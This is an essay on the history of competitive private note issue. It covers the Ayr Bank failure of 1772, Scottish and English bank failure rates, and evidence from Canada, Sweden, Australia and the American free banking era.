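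A rider brought the news to Edinburgh late on Friday, June 12. The panic began when the banks reopened on Monday. The Ayr Bank asked the Bank of Scotland and the Royal Bank for £20,000 each for six months, saying it was only short of cash and that its exposure to the failed London house was no more than £22,000. They refused. It then advertised a £100 reward for the source of the rumors about its solvency. Its head office did not reopen on June 22. Two days later the Edinburgh banks turned down another request and said they would no longer accept its notes, and on June 25 it stopped paying specie. It promised 5 percent interest on its notes until it could pay, much as it would have under the banned option clause.

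By the end of the week only four of Edinburgh's 18 private banks had survived. Eight of Scotland's 11 provincial banks reopened the following Monday, three of them already asking for help. The philosopher David Hume wrote to his friend Smith of "Continual Bankruptcies, universal Loss of Credit, and endless Suspicions." He worried most about the Carron Company, an ironworks that he said employed nearly 10,000 people. The Bank of Scotland helped it through by discounting its bills.

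Lawrence White, whom Shah quotes, argues that the crash did not endanger the Scottish system because it brought down only private houses involved in the Ayr Bank's bills. Rockoff also thinks the more experienced bankers had kept clear. The disagreement is partly about which banks to count. Edinburgh's private banks mostly dealt in bills and did not issue notes, and most of them failed, while most of the note-issuing banks survived. But the crash also threatened the Carron ironworkers' jobs, so 1772 counts as a systemic failure.

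Historians also differ on how long the damage lasted. Rockoff points out that British bankruptcies peaked in 1773 and were back to normal in 1774, when imports had recovered too. Duncan and Nolan find a slower recovery in Scotland's trade with the American colonies. Scottish imports peaked in 1771 and fell until 1774, while Britain's imports from the colonies mostly kept growing until war broke out in 1775. The Ayr Bank may not explain all the difference, since a long boom was probably due to end anyway.

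### Who paid for the failure

The Ayr Bank reopened in September 1772 to redeem notes and closed for good in August 1773. Its partners had unlimited liability, and their estates were worth an estimated £6 million to £7 million. The Bank of Scotland and the Royal Bank agreed to accept Ayr notes with that land as security, partly to protect the public's trust in all Scottish notes.

Kroszner writes that the partners were called on to pay between five and ten pounds for every pound of shares they held. By August 1775, only 112 of the 226 were still solvent. The creditors did much better. According to the account that Duncan and Nolan follow, none of them lost anything, while Kroszner says that noteholders eventually got back most of the face value.

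Kosmetatos (2014), in *The winding-up of the Ayr Bank, 1772–1827*, uses bank archives, court records and family papers to explain why the bank's losses were so large. He mainly blames two things that happened after the bank stopped payment. It sold redeemable annuities to raise cash, which bound it to make regular payments until it bought them back, and it had to sell assets in distress. In 1774 Parliament passed an act that allowed the partners to redeem the annuities. According to Goodspeed, the act authorized a £500,000 bond issue at 5 percent, backed by £3 million in mortgages on the partners' estates. Unwinding the remaining assets took more than 40 years.

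In the later book *The 1772–73 British Credit Crisis*, Kosmetatos rejects the usual view that poor assets sank the bank and compares its failure to that of Northern Rock, the British mortgage lender that lost its short-term funding in 2007. The committee's evidence of insider lending makes it hard to rule out bad loans as part of the cause. Still, if much of the loss came from raising money in a hurry, the run itself destroyed wealth, as Diamond and Dybvig's model predicts.

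Unlimited liability protected noteholders because these partners owned a lot of land. It would have done much less for people holding a poor banker's shilling notes. Even in this case, creditors waited years for the partners' wealth, and releasing it took an act of Parliament.

The Bank of England's part in the crisis is less clear. It offered the Ayr Bank £300,000 on terms so strict that the two banks never completed the deal, yet in January 1773 it lent £160,000 to another Scottish firm, William Alexander and Sons. Kosmetatos regards the Bank of England's response as an early case of a lender of last resort. If he is right, free banking was not solely responsible for the recovery.

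### What Adam Smith concluded

Hume asked Smith whether the events of 1772 affected his theory, and Rockoff thinks they did. In his lectures of the 1760s, Smith told students that only a few people would be ruined even if one bank issued all of Scotland's money and went bankrupt. An early draft of *The Wealth of Nations* compares paper money to a wagon road through the air, which frees the ground beneath for crops. By 1776 Smith had added that commerce carried on the "Daedalian wings" of paper money could not be as secure as commerce on solid ground.

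Smith wanted many competing banks, but he also wanted some legal restrictions on them. He favored a minimum note of £5 because small notes reached poor people who could not judge a bank, whereas the merchants who used large notes would check on the issuer and withdraw in time. Rockoff compares this to modern deposit insurance, which covers small savers and leaves large ones to look after themselves. Smith also supported the 5 percent ceiling on interest. Without it, he thought, credit would go to "prodigals and projectors," since only the reckless would promise 8 or 10 percent. He admitted that such rules violated natural liberty, but he pointed out that laws requiring walls between houses to stop the spread of fire did too.

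Adam Smith offered his rules for lending only as advice. In Book II of *The Wealth of Nations*, he held that a bank should advance a merchant no more than the cash the merchant would otherwise have to keep idle for occasional demands. The Ayr Bank lent more than that.

Duncan and Nolan argue that Smith mainly wanted to keep money itself reliable, and that protecting a particular bank's customers came second. They list five rules he wanted in law: a ceiling on interest, unlimited liability, free entry, redemption on demand and a minimum note denomination. They also find gaps in his account, which says little about the dominance of a few large banks or about who should set and enforce the rules of the note exchange.

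Rockoff doubts that Smith's program would have prevented another failure like the Ayr Bank's. The interest ceiling and the ban on option clauses were already in force when the bank failed, and its managers knew the rules of prudent lending but ignored them. A £5 minimum for notes might have slowed the bank, since large notes would have been harder to keep in circulation, but it could still have borrowed in London.

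### Whether the 1765 rules made matters worse

Goodspeed goes further in *Legislating instability* (2016), finding that the rules of 1765 made the banking system more fragile, though they did not cause the crisis of 1772. Scotland had absorbed severe shocks in 1756 and 1763, when it had many small issuers and option clauses were legal. The Act raised barriers to entry and encouraged consolidation, which left fewer, larger banks whose failure could do more harm. By banning option clauses, it also stopped solvent banks that were short of coin from delaying payment to avoid selling assets at a loss. It did nothing about Scotland's chronic trade deficit and dependence on outside capital. He also finds that unlimited liability softened the effect of the crisis on the wider economy.

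The lobbying supports his account of why the Act passed, since the banks that pressed for restrictions stood to gain from them. The evidence for its effects is more open to dispute. Figures that the historian Rondo Cameron compiled, which Duncan and Nolan reproduce, show what happened to the banks of issue:

| Year | Banks issuing notes | Notes in circulation | Deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5 | £393,000 | £290,000 |
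| 1770 | 12 | £700,000 | £600,000 |
| 1780 | 12 | £1.2 million | £1.0 million |
| 1800 | 18 | £3.5 million | £7.0 million |
| 1815 | 30 | £3.2 million | £15.0 million |
| 1825 | 31 | £4.1 million | £21.0 million |
| 1845 | 19 | £3.4 million | £33.2 million |

The number of note-issuing banks more than doubled in the decade of the Act, and the Ayr Bank opened after the Act took effect, so new banks could evidently still enter the business. But the figures exclude the merchants and small traders whom the Act drove out, and these issuers matter most to Goodspeed's argument.

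It is also uncertain whether an option clause would have saved the Ayr Bank. It would have covered the bank's notes but not the bills falling due in London, which caused much of the pressure. A clause might have done more for smaller banks caught in the panic, though most of those that failed in Edinburgh issued no notes. Goodspeed's explanation is plausible, but there was no Ayr Bank in 1756 or 1763, so comparing those years with 1772 alone cannot separate the effect of the Act's rules from the effect of one very large, badly run bank.

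### The suspension of 1797

The option clause would have had another test in February 1797, when a French force landed in Wales and a rush for gold threatened the Bank of England. The government ordered the Bank to stop paying coin, and Parliament confirmed the order on May 3. The Scottish banks also stopped paying coin, although no law released them from the promise on their notes to pay it.

George Selgin, writing for the Cato Institute, explains that the new law took away summary diligence from anyone to whom a bank offered Bank of England notes, but left creditors free to sue for coin. An English noteholder sued a country bank and won in 1801, but nobody sued a Scottish bank in the 24 years before payments fully resumed in 1821.

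The economist Murray Rothbard, a critic of Scottish banking, took this as a sign that the government had tacitly approved. Selgin's explanation is that many noteholders were also borrowers who relied on cash credits, a kind of overdraft, which the banks could not have kept up while paying out gold. Shortly after the suspension, leading citizens of Edinburgh met and resolved to go on accepting the notes. Selgin's account fits merchants with overdrafts better than rich holders with no debts, who could have profited from a suit once gold rose well above paper after 1808.

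The worst hardship fell on people who needed small change. Employers could not pay wages, and people tore £1 notes into halves and quarters. Within weeks Parliament allowed small notes again, at first temporarily and then until July 1799. That reversal is the strongest evidence against the 1765 ban, because the rule Smith had defended for the sake of the poor left them without money to buy food. In another essay, for the Cato Institute, Selgin argues that option clauses would have let the banks lawfully delay payment while they bought gold in London. That may be true for the first six months, but the clauses could hardly have covered a 24-year suspension.

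The notes kept their value better than one might expect. The note exchange kept working, with banks settling in bills and government securities. Cameron's figures show no growth in notes between 1800 and 1815, when holders could not get gold on demand. But deposits more than doubled, so the restraint applied to notes and not to bank credit as a whole.

### What one country's record can settle

Scottish banks issued competing private notes for more than a century without flooding the country with worthless paper, so competition among private issuers need not have that result. In 1826 the government proposed changing Scotland's note issues but gave way to fierce opposition. The banking history on Electric Scotland calls the total loss on the notes of defaulting Scottish banks "surprisingly small," though it gives no figure in that passage. But the Ayr Bank shows that rivals and a note exchange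 do not always catch a reckless bank in time.

With only one large failure in 129 years, the true risk of such a bank appearing could be much higher or lower than Scotland's experience suggests. It is also hard to tell which feature made the system stable, because Scottish banks had wealthy partners, many branches and a note exchange at the same time.

Scotland also depended on London throughout. Its banks kept reserves there, the Ayr Bank raised money there, and in 1797 the whole system stopped paying gold when the Bank of England did. Scotland's experience therefore cannot show how free banks would fare without a larger financial center to draw on. For the same reason, historians dispute how free Scottish banking was, and whether its lower failure rate than England's came from competition or from other differences between the two countries.

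## Comparing countries with and without a dominant issuer

England is the obvious country to compare with Scotland. Kroszner uses it as a benchmark because much the same economic shocks hit both countries while their banking laws differed greatly. But England had hundreds of private note issuers, plus one privileged bank and a law that kept the others small, so it did not have central issuance.

### England's six-partner rule

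The Bank of England received its charter in 1694. In 1708, in return for its help with government debt, Parliament barred any other English partnership of more than six people from issuing notes. White describes the results in his chapter of Dowd's collection. Small local firms came to supply the notes outside London, and Sir Henry Parnell complained in 1833 that "every cobbler and cheesemonger" could open a bank. Six partners rarely had enough capital to survive a large loss or open offices in other towns.

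Scottish law did not limit the number of partners a bank could have. By 1826 the Commercial Banking Company of Scotland had 521 partners and 31 branches, and the year-old National Bank of Scotland had 1,238 partners.

The panic of 1825 and 1826 tested both systems. In England, 73 banks stopped payment in a single month, and only 10 ever resumed business. One member of Parliament said that 700 or 800 country banks, almost the whole industry, had asked the Bank of England for help, and the Bank itself nearly ran out of coin. In Scotland, the panic unsettled four small banks. One retired, apparently solvent, and a larger bank took over another. The other two failed but paid their creditors in full. The owners of one of these, the Fife Bank, had to pay £5,500 for every £50 share.

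Ireland's change of law in 1824 helps show how much the six-partner rule mattered. Until then Ireland had the English rule, with poor results. Parliament then allowed Irish banks any number of partners, each with unlimited liability. White's *What You Should Know About Free Banking History* quotes the historian Howard Bodenhorn, who found that failures were infrequent after that and losses minimal. So a good part of England's trouble probably came from a restriction that existed to protect the dominant issuer. Lifting the rule did not fix England's problems quickly, though. After England began to allow larger banks, more than 200 opened in 1835 and 1836, and many had not learned to keep enough coin when the panic of 1837 hit.

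### Failure rates, and how the choice of years changes them

White's statistical case is based on counts of bankruptcies, including those of banks that later paid everyone. He compared the number of bankruptcies with the number of banks for each year from 1809 to 1830. He used this period because his English figures come from J. W. Gilbart's 1837 history, which covers only those years.

In *White's Free-Banking Thesis* (1988), Sechrest extended the Scottish series back to 1772. He favored free banking but doubted that Scotland had practiced it. White responded by extending the series further back, to 1716.

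| Calculation | Scottish failures per 1,000 banks a year | English failures per 1,000 banks a year |
|---|---|---|
| White's original figures, 1809–30 | 4.0 | 18.1 |
| White's revised figures, 1809–30 | 7.8 | 18.1 |
| Sechrest: Scotland 1772–1830, England 1809–30 | 13.3 | 14.1 or 18.1 |
| White's reply: Scotland 1716–1830, England 1800–30 plus six earlier years | 7.3 | 14.9 |

England has the higher rate in every row, but the gap ranges from more than fourfold to almost nothing.

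White's revision came mainly from changing what counts as a bank. An English bank needed a separate license for each office that issued notes, up to four, and Gilbart's totals count licenses. To match this, White first counted each Scottish bank's first three branches as separate banks. He dropped the adjustment because it made Scotland, where branches were much more common, look too good. His revised table still counts some English banks several times, so it probably errs in England's favor.

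The Scottish rate is also based on very few bankruptcies. White's revised table lists seven in 22 years. That is about 8.8 per thousand banks a year, not the 7.8 he prints, and one bankruptcy more or less moves the rate by more than a point. Sechrest names two more banks that failed in 1821, the Galloway Bank and the Kilmarnock Banking Company, citing Sydney Checkland's history of Scottish banking, which both sides treat as the authority. White later checked his dates against Checkland's book and still recorded no failure for 1821. Including the two would raise Scotland's rate to about 11 per thousand.

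Sechrest's result depends heavily on 1772, the year of the Ayr Bank crisis. *Free Banking in Scotland* (1991), a second article by Sechrest, gives a Scottish failure rate of 451.6 per thousand for that year, which would correspond to 14 failures among 31 banks. Those 14 are probably the Ayr Bank and the 13 Edinburgh private bankers that Checkland says fell with it. Averaged over 59 years, 1772 alone accounts for 7.7 of the 13.3 per thousand that Sechrest reported. Most of the private bankers issued no notes, but the English figures cover only note issuers. Sechrest also had no English figure for 1772, although the panic began with a bankruptcy in London, so the comparison includes the crisis only for Scotland.

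Sechrest's lower English figure looks like a mistake, because 14.1 is the average number of English bankruptcies per year in White's table, not a rate per thousand.

Starting in 1716 distorts the average in the other direction, because Scotland had only a handful of banks before 1760 and those quiet years count as much as later years with more than 30 banks.

Sechrest reported that the difference between the countries was not statistically significant at the 1 percent level. White replied in *Free Banking in Scotland* (1991) that such a test is for random samples, whereas he had every yearly figure for Scotland. Dowd reran the test in a comment on the exchange and got a p-value of about 2.5 percent, which makes the difference significant at the common 5 percent level but not at the 1 percent level Sechrest used.

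The countries differ more clearly in how much the public lost. An 1841 estimate cited by White put the public's total losses from all Scottish bank failures up to then at £32,000, or about 1 percent of the notes in circulation in 1845. The same source put London's losses in the previous year alone at twice that amount. The estimate was published in 1844, during the political fight over Scottish notes, so it may understate Scotland's losses, but they would have to be many times larger to change the result.

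Rothbard, in *The Myth of Free Banking in Scotland* (1988), objected that a low number of bank failures does not prove that a banking system is sound. Failure is the market's penalty for lending too much, so a system with few failures may be letting credit grow unchecked. He noted that American bank failures also fell after the government began insuring deposits. He added that White had offered no data on prices or the money supply, and that Checkland records about a dozen Scottish crises between the 1760s and the 1840s, in much the same years as England's.

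*Rothbard's First Impressions on Free Banking in Scotland Were Correct*, published by AIER, a free-market American think tank, responds that Scottish banks did fail, but less often, and that Scotland also had more bank offices per person and a smaller gap between deposit and loan rates. Those facts show that the banks served customers well, but they do not address Rothbard's point about booms and slumps. White blames the Bank of England for the worst of the shocks and describes his evidence for milder cycles in Scotland as suggestive. The question remains unsettled because, as Sechrest notes, no reliable economic statistics exist for Scotland alone.

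### Whether Scotland was free

Rothbard praised the Scottish banks in 1983, but by 1988 he thought they had been "neither free nor superior." Sechrest called the system part free banking and part central banking. If they are right, Scotland's good record is not evidence in favor of competition.

Part of the dispute concerns the three chartered banks: the Bank of Scotland, the Royal Bank and the British Linen Company. Only their owners had limited liability, and customs officers had orders to accept only these banks' notes for duties. Kroszner and the economist Tyler Cowen suggested that the charters weakened competition. Jack Carr and Frank Mathewson argued that compulsory unlimited liability kept new banks out by preventing founders from choosing how to share the risk of bankruptcy with creditors. A year later, they and Sherry Glied wrote again about the chartered banks' privileges.

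White replies that in 1845 the three chartered banks ranked first, fourth and seventh by notes issued, with about 30 percent of the total between them. Five newer banks had as much paid-up capital as the Bank of Scotland. He also argues that unlimited liability cannot have been much of a burden, because the other banks kept it for 20 years after the law of 1862 let them drop it. They gave it up only after the City of Glasgow Bank failed in 1878.

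White's market shares are persuasive for the years after 1810, but Kroszner says the three chartered banks at first held most of the country's banking assets. The argument from 1862 is weaker because the Act of 1845 had closed note issue to newcomers. The banks that kept unlimited liability were therefore established firms with a protected market, and their choice is little evidence of what a founder in 1800 would have preferred.

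The critics also doubt that Scottish notes were redeemable in practice. Checkland described the system as one of "continuous partial suspension of payments," in which a customer who wanted a large sum in gold could expect the bank to object and hand over only a little coin, perhaps with a bill on London. Rothbard recounts how the Edinburgh banks set up Archibald Trotter in Glasgow in the 1750s with a stock of Glasgow notes to redeem. The Glasgow banks stalled, and Trotter spent four years in court to win a nominal victory. Rothbard thinks this resistance to redemption explains how the banks could let their coin reserves fall so low.

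White accepts Checkland's description for the sake of argument but denies that it makes the notes inconvertible, because a holder who received a draft on London still got full value on demand. He reasons that if banks did not compete by readily handing over large amounts of gold, customers probably cared more about other things. This is a fair reply for ordinary customers, but it also means that the threat of a run for gold, which free banking theory relies on to discipline bankers, was weaker in Scotland than the words on the notes implied.

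The dispute over whether Scottish banks depended on London matters most for the question of systemic failure. Rothbard held that Scottish banks "pyramided" their notes on the Bank of England, meaning they issued far more than their coin could support and counted on London to make up the difference. Frank Fetter, a historian of British monetary policy, wrote that the private Scottish banks kept most of their reserves as claims on the three chartered banks, which kept theirs largely on deposit at the Bank of England. Sechrest lists occasions when help came from London: £404,000 in the crisis of 1793, and credits of £500,000 for the Royal Bank and £200,000 for the Bank of Scotland in November 1830.

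The money in 1793 seems to have come from the government, not the Bank of England. Rothbard himself describes it as bills issued by the government, and AIER's account agrees that it was short-term Treasury debt. AIER adds that Scottish banks also borrowed in Amsterdam and Hamburg, yet Dutch bankers are not considered their lenders of last resort. By 1991 Sechrest had conceded that White dealt "rather plausibly" with the charge that Scotland depended on London.

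A Treasury loan in a panic is still a public rescue, whichever office issues it. *Banking without a Central Bank* (White 1991) presents the traditional view that Scotland came close enough to laissez-faire for its banks to behave essentially as unregulated banks would. That describes well how they competed for customers and exchanged each other's notes, but it is less accurate about their conduct in a crisis, because they could raise money in London and, in 1793 at least, from the state.

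### Canada, the United States and the value of branches

Canada is the other favorite example of free banking's advocates, and it contrasts more sharply with the United States than Scotland does with England. White reports that Canada escaped the panics that struck the United States in the late nineteenth century. It had no central bank until 1935, and none of its banks failed in the Great Depression, when thousands of American banks did. In his account, the government created the Bank of Canada out of nationalism and a hope that it could end the Depression, not because the banks had performed badly.

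Canadian banks issued their own notes, but they also had branches across the country, while most American states limited banks to one office or a few. Either difference could explain the record.

A made-up example shows why branches help. Suppose ten towns each have a bank with £100,000 of loans and £10,000 of capital. Each town has a one in ten chance of a bad harvest every year, and a bad harvest costs its bank a tenth of its loans, which wipes out its capital. On average, one of the ten banks fails each year. Now suppose a single bank has a branch in every town, with £1 million of loans and £100,000 of capital. One bad harvest costs it £10,000, a tenth of its capital. It loses all its capital only if the harvest fails in all ten towns in the same year. If the harvests are independent, the chance of that is one in ten billion. If the harvests always fail together, because the same storms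 hit every town, the chance is one in ten, the same as for each separate bank.

Whether private banks issued notes distinguishes stable banking systems from unstable ones much less well. English country banks and American free banks also issued notes, and many of them closed. The United States had a central bank from 1914, yet thousands of its small banks failed in the 1930s. The banks that failed were mostly small and tied to one place, whoever issued the currency. Briones and Rockoff (2005), in *Do Economists Reach a Conclusion on Free-Banking Episodes?*, attribute the weaker American results of the free banking era to limits on branches and the bond-secured system of note issue rather than to free entry.

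The effects of private notes and branch banking are hard to separate completely. White argues that the right to issue notes made branches affordable, because a branch could stock its till with its own bank's notes at almost no cost, while a bank without that right had to stock each branch with coin. Private notes may therefore have helped Canada indirectly by making its branch network cheaper to run.

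The Canadian banks were not quite on their own either. Kurt Schuler, in his chapter in Dowd's collection, dates central banking in Canada from 1914, and by the 1930s the finance ministry could already lend to banks. The Depression also hurt Canada badly, even though its banks were sound.

### Sweden under charters

Sweden has the cleanest record. Between 1831 and 1902, its private banks issued notes in competition with the Riksbank, which parliament owned. Jonung reports in *Free Banking in Sweden* that no private bank failed and that private notes always exchanged one for one with the Riksbank's.

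Several earlier private banks in Sweden (*diskonter*) had relied on Riksbank loans and collapsed between 1815 and 1817. An ordinance of 1824 let private banks open again but required their charters to state that they could never expect public support. The owners of the *diskonter* had also had unlimited liability, so unlimited liability alone cannot explain why the later banks did better. Unlike the *diskonter*, the later banks were independent of the Riksbank, and the state refused to promise them a rescue. This contrast fits free-banking advocates' claim that banks behave better when nobody stands ready to save them, but one pair of episodes is thin evidence, and the collapse came just after a long European war.

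Sweden is also an awkward example for advocates of free banking because entry was not free. A founder needed a charter from the Crown, which had to be renewed at least every ten years. A law of 1846 required at least one million kronor in subscribed capital and limited a bank's note issue according to its cash and securities. The bank had to keep part of its capital as collateral in a safe that needed two keys, one held by the bank and the other by a representative of the Crown. It also sent its accounts to the Crown every quarter. In the terms defined earlier, Sweden had entry by permission, with a large state bank as a competitor. The private banks redeemed their notes in those of the dominant issuer, the Riksbank, whereas Scottish banks redeemed theirs in coin.

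The Swedish case shows that several private issuers can operate alongside a central one for 70 years without a failure, but not that open entry would have worked as well, because Sweden never tried it.

### Australia in 1893

Australia had the features that White credits for Scotland's success. Its banks were large, competitive and widely branched, accepted one another's notes at par, and faced few legal restrictions. In early 1893, after a roughly ten-year real estate boom had ended, 13 of the 26 trading banks suspended payment. White calls this the worst financial crisis known under free banking. A critical blog post, *Free Banking in Scotland* (2013), blames a property bubble for a depression deeper than the one Australia had in the 1930s.

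Defenders of free banking blame other causes. Selgin found no sign in the banks' reserve ratios that they had issued too much money. He thinks British investors financed the boom and stopped sending money after Barings, a London bank, got into trouble in 1890. Dowd argues that the banks had enough capital, and that the government frightened the public by intervening clumsily when the first lenders failed. Other measures let suspended banks reorganize on such favorable terms that more banks suspended. All but one of the suspended banks soon reopened.

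Dowd's point probably explains why so many banks closed at once. Selgin's evidence on reserves only partly answers the critics. Normal reserves show that the note exchange was working and that the banks had not issued too many notes, but they don't show whether the loans were sound, and White acknowledges that some of the banks had lent badly. Because the banks had lent into one national property boom, having branches in many places did not protect them from losses that hit everywhere at once.

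### Surveys of many episodes

Comparing more countries should reduce the influence of any one of them. Schuler counts about 60 episodes in which several private issuers competed. Dowd reviewed the nine that the first edition of his collection covered in detail and judged that "most if not all can be considered as reasonably successful." Historical work of this kind also led Milton Friedman, who had rejected free banking in 1960, to conclude with Anna Schwartz in 1986 that he had done so too hastily.

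Briones and Rockoff surveyed what economists had written on six of the best-studied cases of free banking. None was free of legal restrictions, so Briones and Rockoff prefer the term "lightly regulated." They found considerable agreement that Scotland, Canada and parts of the United States did well, though some economists partly credited Scotland's success to unlimited liability or to the large chartered banks. They considered Chile a poor test because a small ruling elite controlled both the government and the banks.

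Switzerland's system ended in a crisis, but Briones and Rockoff hesitate to blame competition. An 1881 federal law made it harder for the public to tell one bank's notes from another's. People then had less reason to redeem a weak bank's notes first, and a bank that issued too many notes could pass part of the cost to its rivals. Economists still disagree about how well the Swiss banks did before the law.

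They also warn that free banking attracts scholars with strong views, more of whom favor markets than regulation. This applies to much of the evidence here, because White, Selgin, Dowd and Schuler wrote most of the country studies and all sympathize with free banking. Rothbard and Sechrest, their fiercest critics on Scotland, wanted even less government involvement in banking than Scotland had. The historians with no stake in the argument, especially Checkland, described the banks in detail but did not set out to test the theory.

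Adding more countries to the sample does not remove the problem of Scotland's reliance on London, because other successful free banking systems had similar outside support. Goodhart, whom the 2013 blog post cites, suggested that Swiss banks owed their stability to the Paris market, backed by the Bank of France, and that Canadian banks relied on New York in a similar way. London had no such outside market to turn to in a panic, so free banking there would have tested whether free banks could manage without one. As White observes, it was never tried there.

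## What American bank records show about free banks

Scotland never had more than a few dozen note-issuing banks at once, too few to show how often banks fail under competition. The United States had hundreds of free banks, and the laws that let them open also required them to report their financial condition to a state official. Economists have used those reports to follow individual banks from opening to closing and to calculate how much their noteholders recovered.

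### Entry by vote and entry by rule

Before 1837, the hard part of starting an American bank was getting a charter from a legislature. In a satirical guide from that year, quoted by the Cato Institute, Richard Hildreth told founders to ask for a bank "solely on public grounds" and to win over stubborn opponents with shares.

Where charters were scarce, existing banks could earn more. In 1854 Philadelphia's banks, which needed charters, paid dividends averaging 11.4 percent of their stock's face value, while New York's, which faced free entry, paid 8.9 percent (Rockoff 1974, *The Free Banking Era*). Rockoff thinks the most likely reason is that Pennsylvania's legislature was unwilling to create rivals. But a charter system did not always produce high profits, since Boston's banks paid only 8.7 percent even though Massachusetts had no working free banks yet.

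Free banking laws let people open a bank by meeting the fixed conditions described earlier, without a vote of the legislature. The minimum capital ranged from $25,000 to $100,000, depending on the state. A free bank deposited approved state or federal bonds with a state official, usually the auditor, and received signed notes worth up to a set percentage of the bonds' value. It kept the interest on the bonds and could issue as many notes as they covered, whereas a chartered bank printed its own notes, usually up to two or three times its capital.

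If a bank refused to pay coin to even one noteholder, the state could close it and sell the bonds. If the bonds lost value, the bank had to deposit more or withdraw some of its notes. Many states also imposed double liability, which let creditors of a failed bank collect an additional sum from each stockholder equal to the stockholder's original investment.

Even so, a founder could start with very little money. Dwyer describes someone with $5,000 who borrows enough to buy some bonds, exchanges them for notes, buys more bonds with the notes, and repeats this until the original loan is paid off. The bank ends up with $50,000 of bonds backing $50,000 of notes, $5,000 in coin, and a $45,000 loan to its owner. If the bonds pay 6 percent, the owner collects $3,000 a year on an outlay of $5,000. That income lasts only while the bank stays open, which gives the owner a good reason to keep redeeming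 notes. But the noteholders have little protection beyond the bonds and whatever a court can recover from the owner.

It is unclear whether free banking laws brought in many more banks. Dwyer cites one study, based on simple counts, that found no increase in entry, and another, based on an economic model, that found an increase.

### The wildcats

In the traditional account of free banking, a fraudulent speculator opens a bank "where the wildcats roamed," too far from any town for people to redeem its notes, then spends the notes in distant markets and disappears. In his 1903 history of American banking, John Jay Knox called free banking the darkest page in Indiana's financial history. The historian Bray Hammond thought people in states that banned banks had been better off than those in Michigan, Wisconsin, Indiana and Illinois.

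In 1838 Michigan's bank commissioners inspected the Jackson County Bank, where the teller showed them nine boxes that supposedly held $1,000 in silver each. The box the teller chose to open was full of half dollars. The other eight had only a layer of silver on top, with lead and nails underneath in seven of them and broken window glass in the eighth.

Michigan's law of March 1837 made such frauds easy. It let banks secure their notes with mortgages on land and even personal pledges. Founders filed their papers with county officials, so the commissioners had to search for banks they had never heard of. Banks across the country then stopped redeeming their notes in coin, and in June the legislature let Michigan's banks do the same. A founder could now issue notes against overvalued land without having to redeem them. The number of banks in the state rose from 9 in January 1837 to 40 in February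 1838, then fell back to 9 by September 1839.

Rockoff points out that the bond rules also made it easier for a remote bank to avoid redemption. A single protest could lead the state to pay every noteholder equally, so each holder had a reason to let someone else make the journey.

Dwyer estimates that holders of Michigan free bank notes lost between 30 and 60 percent of face value, or up to about $1.2 million. But Dove, Pecquet and Thies (2014) estimate in *The Michigan Free Bank Experience* that the wildcat period lasted less than a year and involved perhaps a dozen wildcat banks.

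### Counting the banks in four states

In *New Evidence on the Free Banking Era* (1983), Rolnick and Weber checked the traditional account against state auditors' reports. They chose New York because historians thought its free banks the soundest, Minnesota because its free banks had one of the worst reputations, and Wisconsin and Indiana because both states had gone through good and bad periods. For each bank, they looked for the dates it was open and the price at which it finally redeemed its notes. They counted a closed bank as a failure only if it redeemed its notes below par.

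| State | Free banks | Closed by 1863 | Failed, out of banks with redemption records | Estimated loss to noteholders | Loss per dollar of failed banks' notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 449 | 160 (36%) | 34 of 445 (8%) | $597,000 | 26 cents |
| Wisconsin | 140 | 79 (56%) | 37 of 140 (26%) | $503,000 | 24 cents |
| Indiana | 104 | 89 (86%) | 24 of 77 (31%) | $374,000 | 11 to 15 cents |
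| Minnesota | 16 | 11 (69%) | 9 of 16 (56%) | $165,000 | 71 cents |
| All four | 709 | 339 (48%) | 104 of 678 (15%) | $1.6 million | |

Fewer than a third of the banks that closed are known to have paid noteholders less than par. To estimate noteholders' losses, Rolnick and Weber multiplied each failed bank's last reported circulation by the fraction it did not redeem. They had circulation figures for 88 of the 104 failures and assumed similar losses at the other 16. Losses at the 88 banks alone total $1.4 million. The estimate rises to $2.1 million if all 31 banks without redemption records are treated as failures.

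They also estimated the risk of holding a free bank note picked at random. In New York such a note was never worth less than 99 cents on the dollar, judging by what the banks eventually paid. In Wisconsin the value fell to 88 cents in January 1861, and in Indiana the low was 92 cents in 1853. In Minnesota it was 50 cents or less until the middle of 1859.

The banks also lasted longer than the wildcat stories imply. In the three larger states they stayed open for an average of 6.3 years, and only 14 percent lasted less than a year. Indiana's banks lasted an average of only two years.

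These averages allow a rough comparison with Britain. The 95 failures in New York, Wisconsin and Indiana, spread over about 4,350 years of bank operation, come to roughly 20 a year per thousand banks. White's figure for England was 18.1, and his revised figure for Scotland was 7.8. The British series also count bankrupt banks that later paid everyone, so if anything the comparison makes the American record look better than it was.

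### What the four-state figures leave out

The estimate covers only noteholders. Rolnick and Weber had no data on the losses of depositors or shareholders, and they did not count what noteholders lost by waiting for the auditor to sell the bonds. Other omissions make the losses look too large. Some people had accepted the notes at a discount, some notes may have been redeemed at par before the bank failed, and some holders may have recovered more by suing the owners.

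The figures also don't show who lost the money. Dwyer describes how Wisconsin's banks decided in 1861 to stop accepting ten banks' notes at par. They announced the decision only after some businesses had paid their workers in those notes, and the workers rioted.

Rolnick and Weber wanted to include Michigan, but a fire had destroyed the commissioners' records. They did find one report, from January 1839, in which the commissioners were confident that all but two of more than 20 free banks in liquidation had enough assets to pay their noteholders. That is hard to believe, because Dwyer cites an attorney general's report from later in 1839 that put redemption at about 39 cents on the dollar. A likely explanation is that the commissioners trusted appraisals of the land backing the notes, and the land sold for far less when many banks were closing at once.

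The biggest omission from Rolnick and Weber's four-state sample is Illinois, which had more free banks than any state except New York. *Illinois Free Banking Experience* (Economopoulos 1988) applied their method there and found that 91 of the 140 banks with redemption records had failed. Noteholders lost up to $3.5 million, more than in the other four states combined. Adding Illinois to the sample raises the share of banks that failed from 15 to 24 percent and roughly triples the losses.

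Nearly all the losses from Illinois free banks came in 1861. Only two of the banks failed before then, and their noteholders lost about 8 cents on the dollar. Another 89 failed in 1861, and their noteholders lost about 33 cents on the dollar. A study that ended in 1860 would have ranked Illinois among the safest free banking states. Rockoff's count of losses in all the states, about $1.9 million, stops in 1860.

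### Bonds that supported too many notes

Rockoff wanted to know why similar laws worked well in New York and badly elsewhere. He blamed the way officials valued the bonds.

Suppose a founder buys bonds with a face value of $100,000 for their market price of $80,000. If the state accepts bonds at face value, the founder gets $100,000 in notes. In Dwyer's version, the public is a little wary and gives only $90,000 worth of goods for the notes. The founder has made $10,000 and can leave town. The state then closes the bank, sells the bonds for $80,000 and pays noteholders 80 cents for each dollar of notes. They gave up $90,000 in goods, so they lose the $10,000 that the founder gained. If the state had valued the bonds at their market price, the founder would have received only $80,000 in notes and could not have profited this way.

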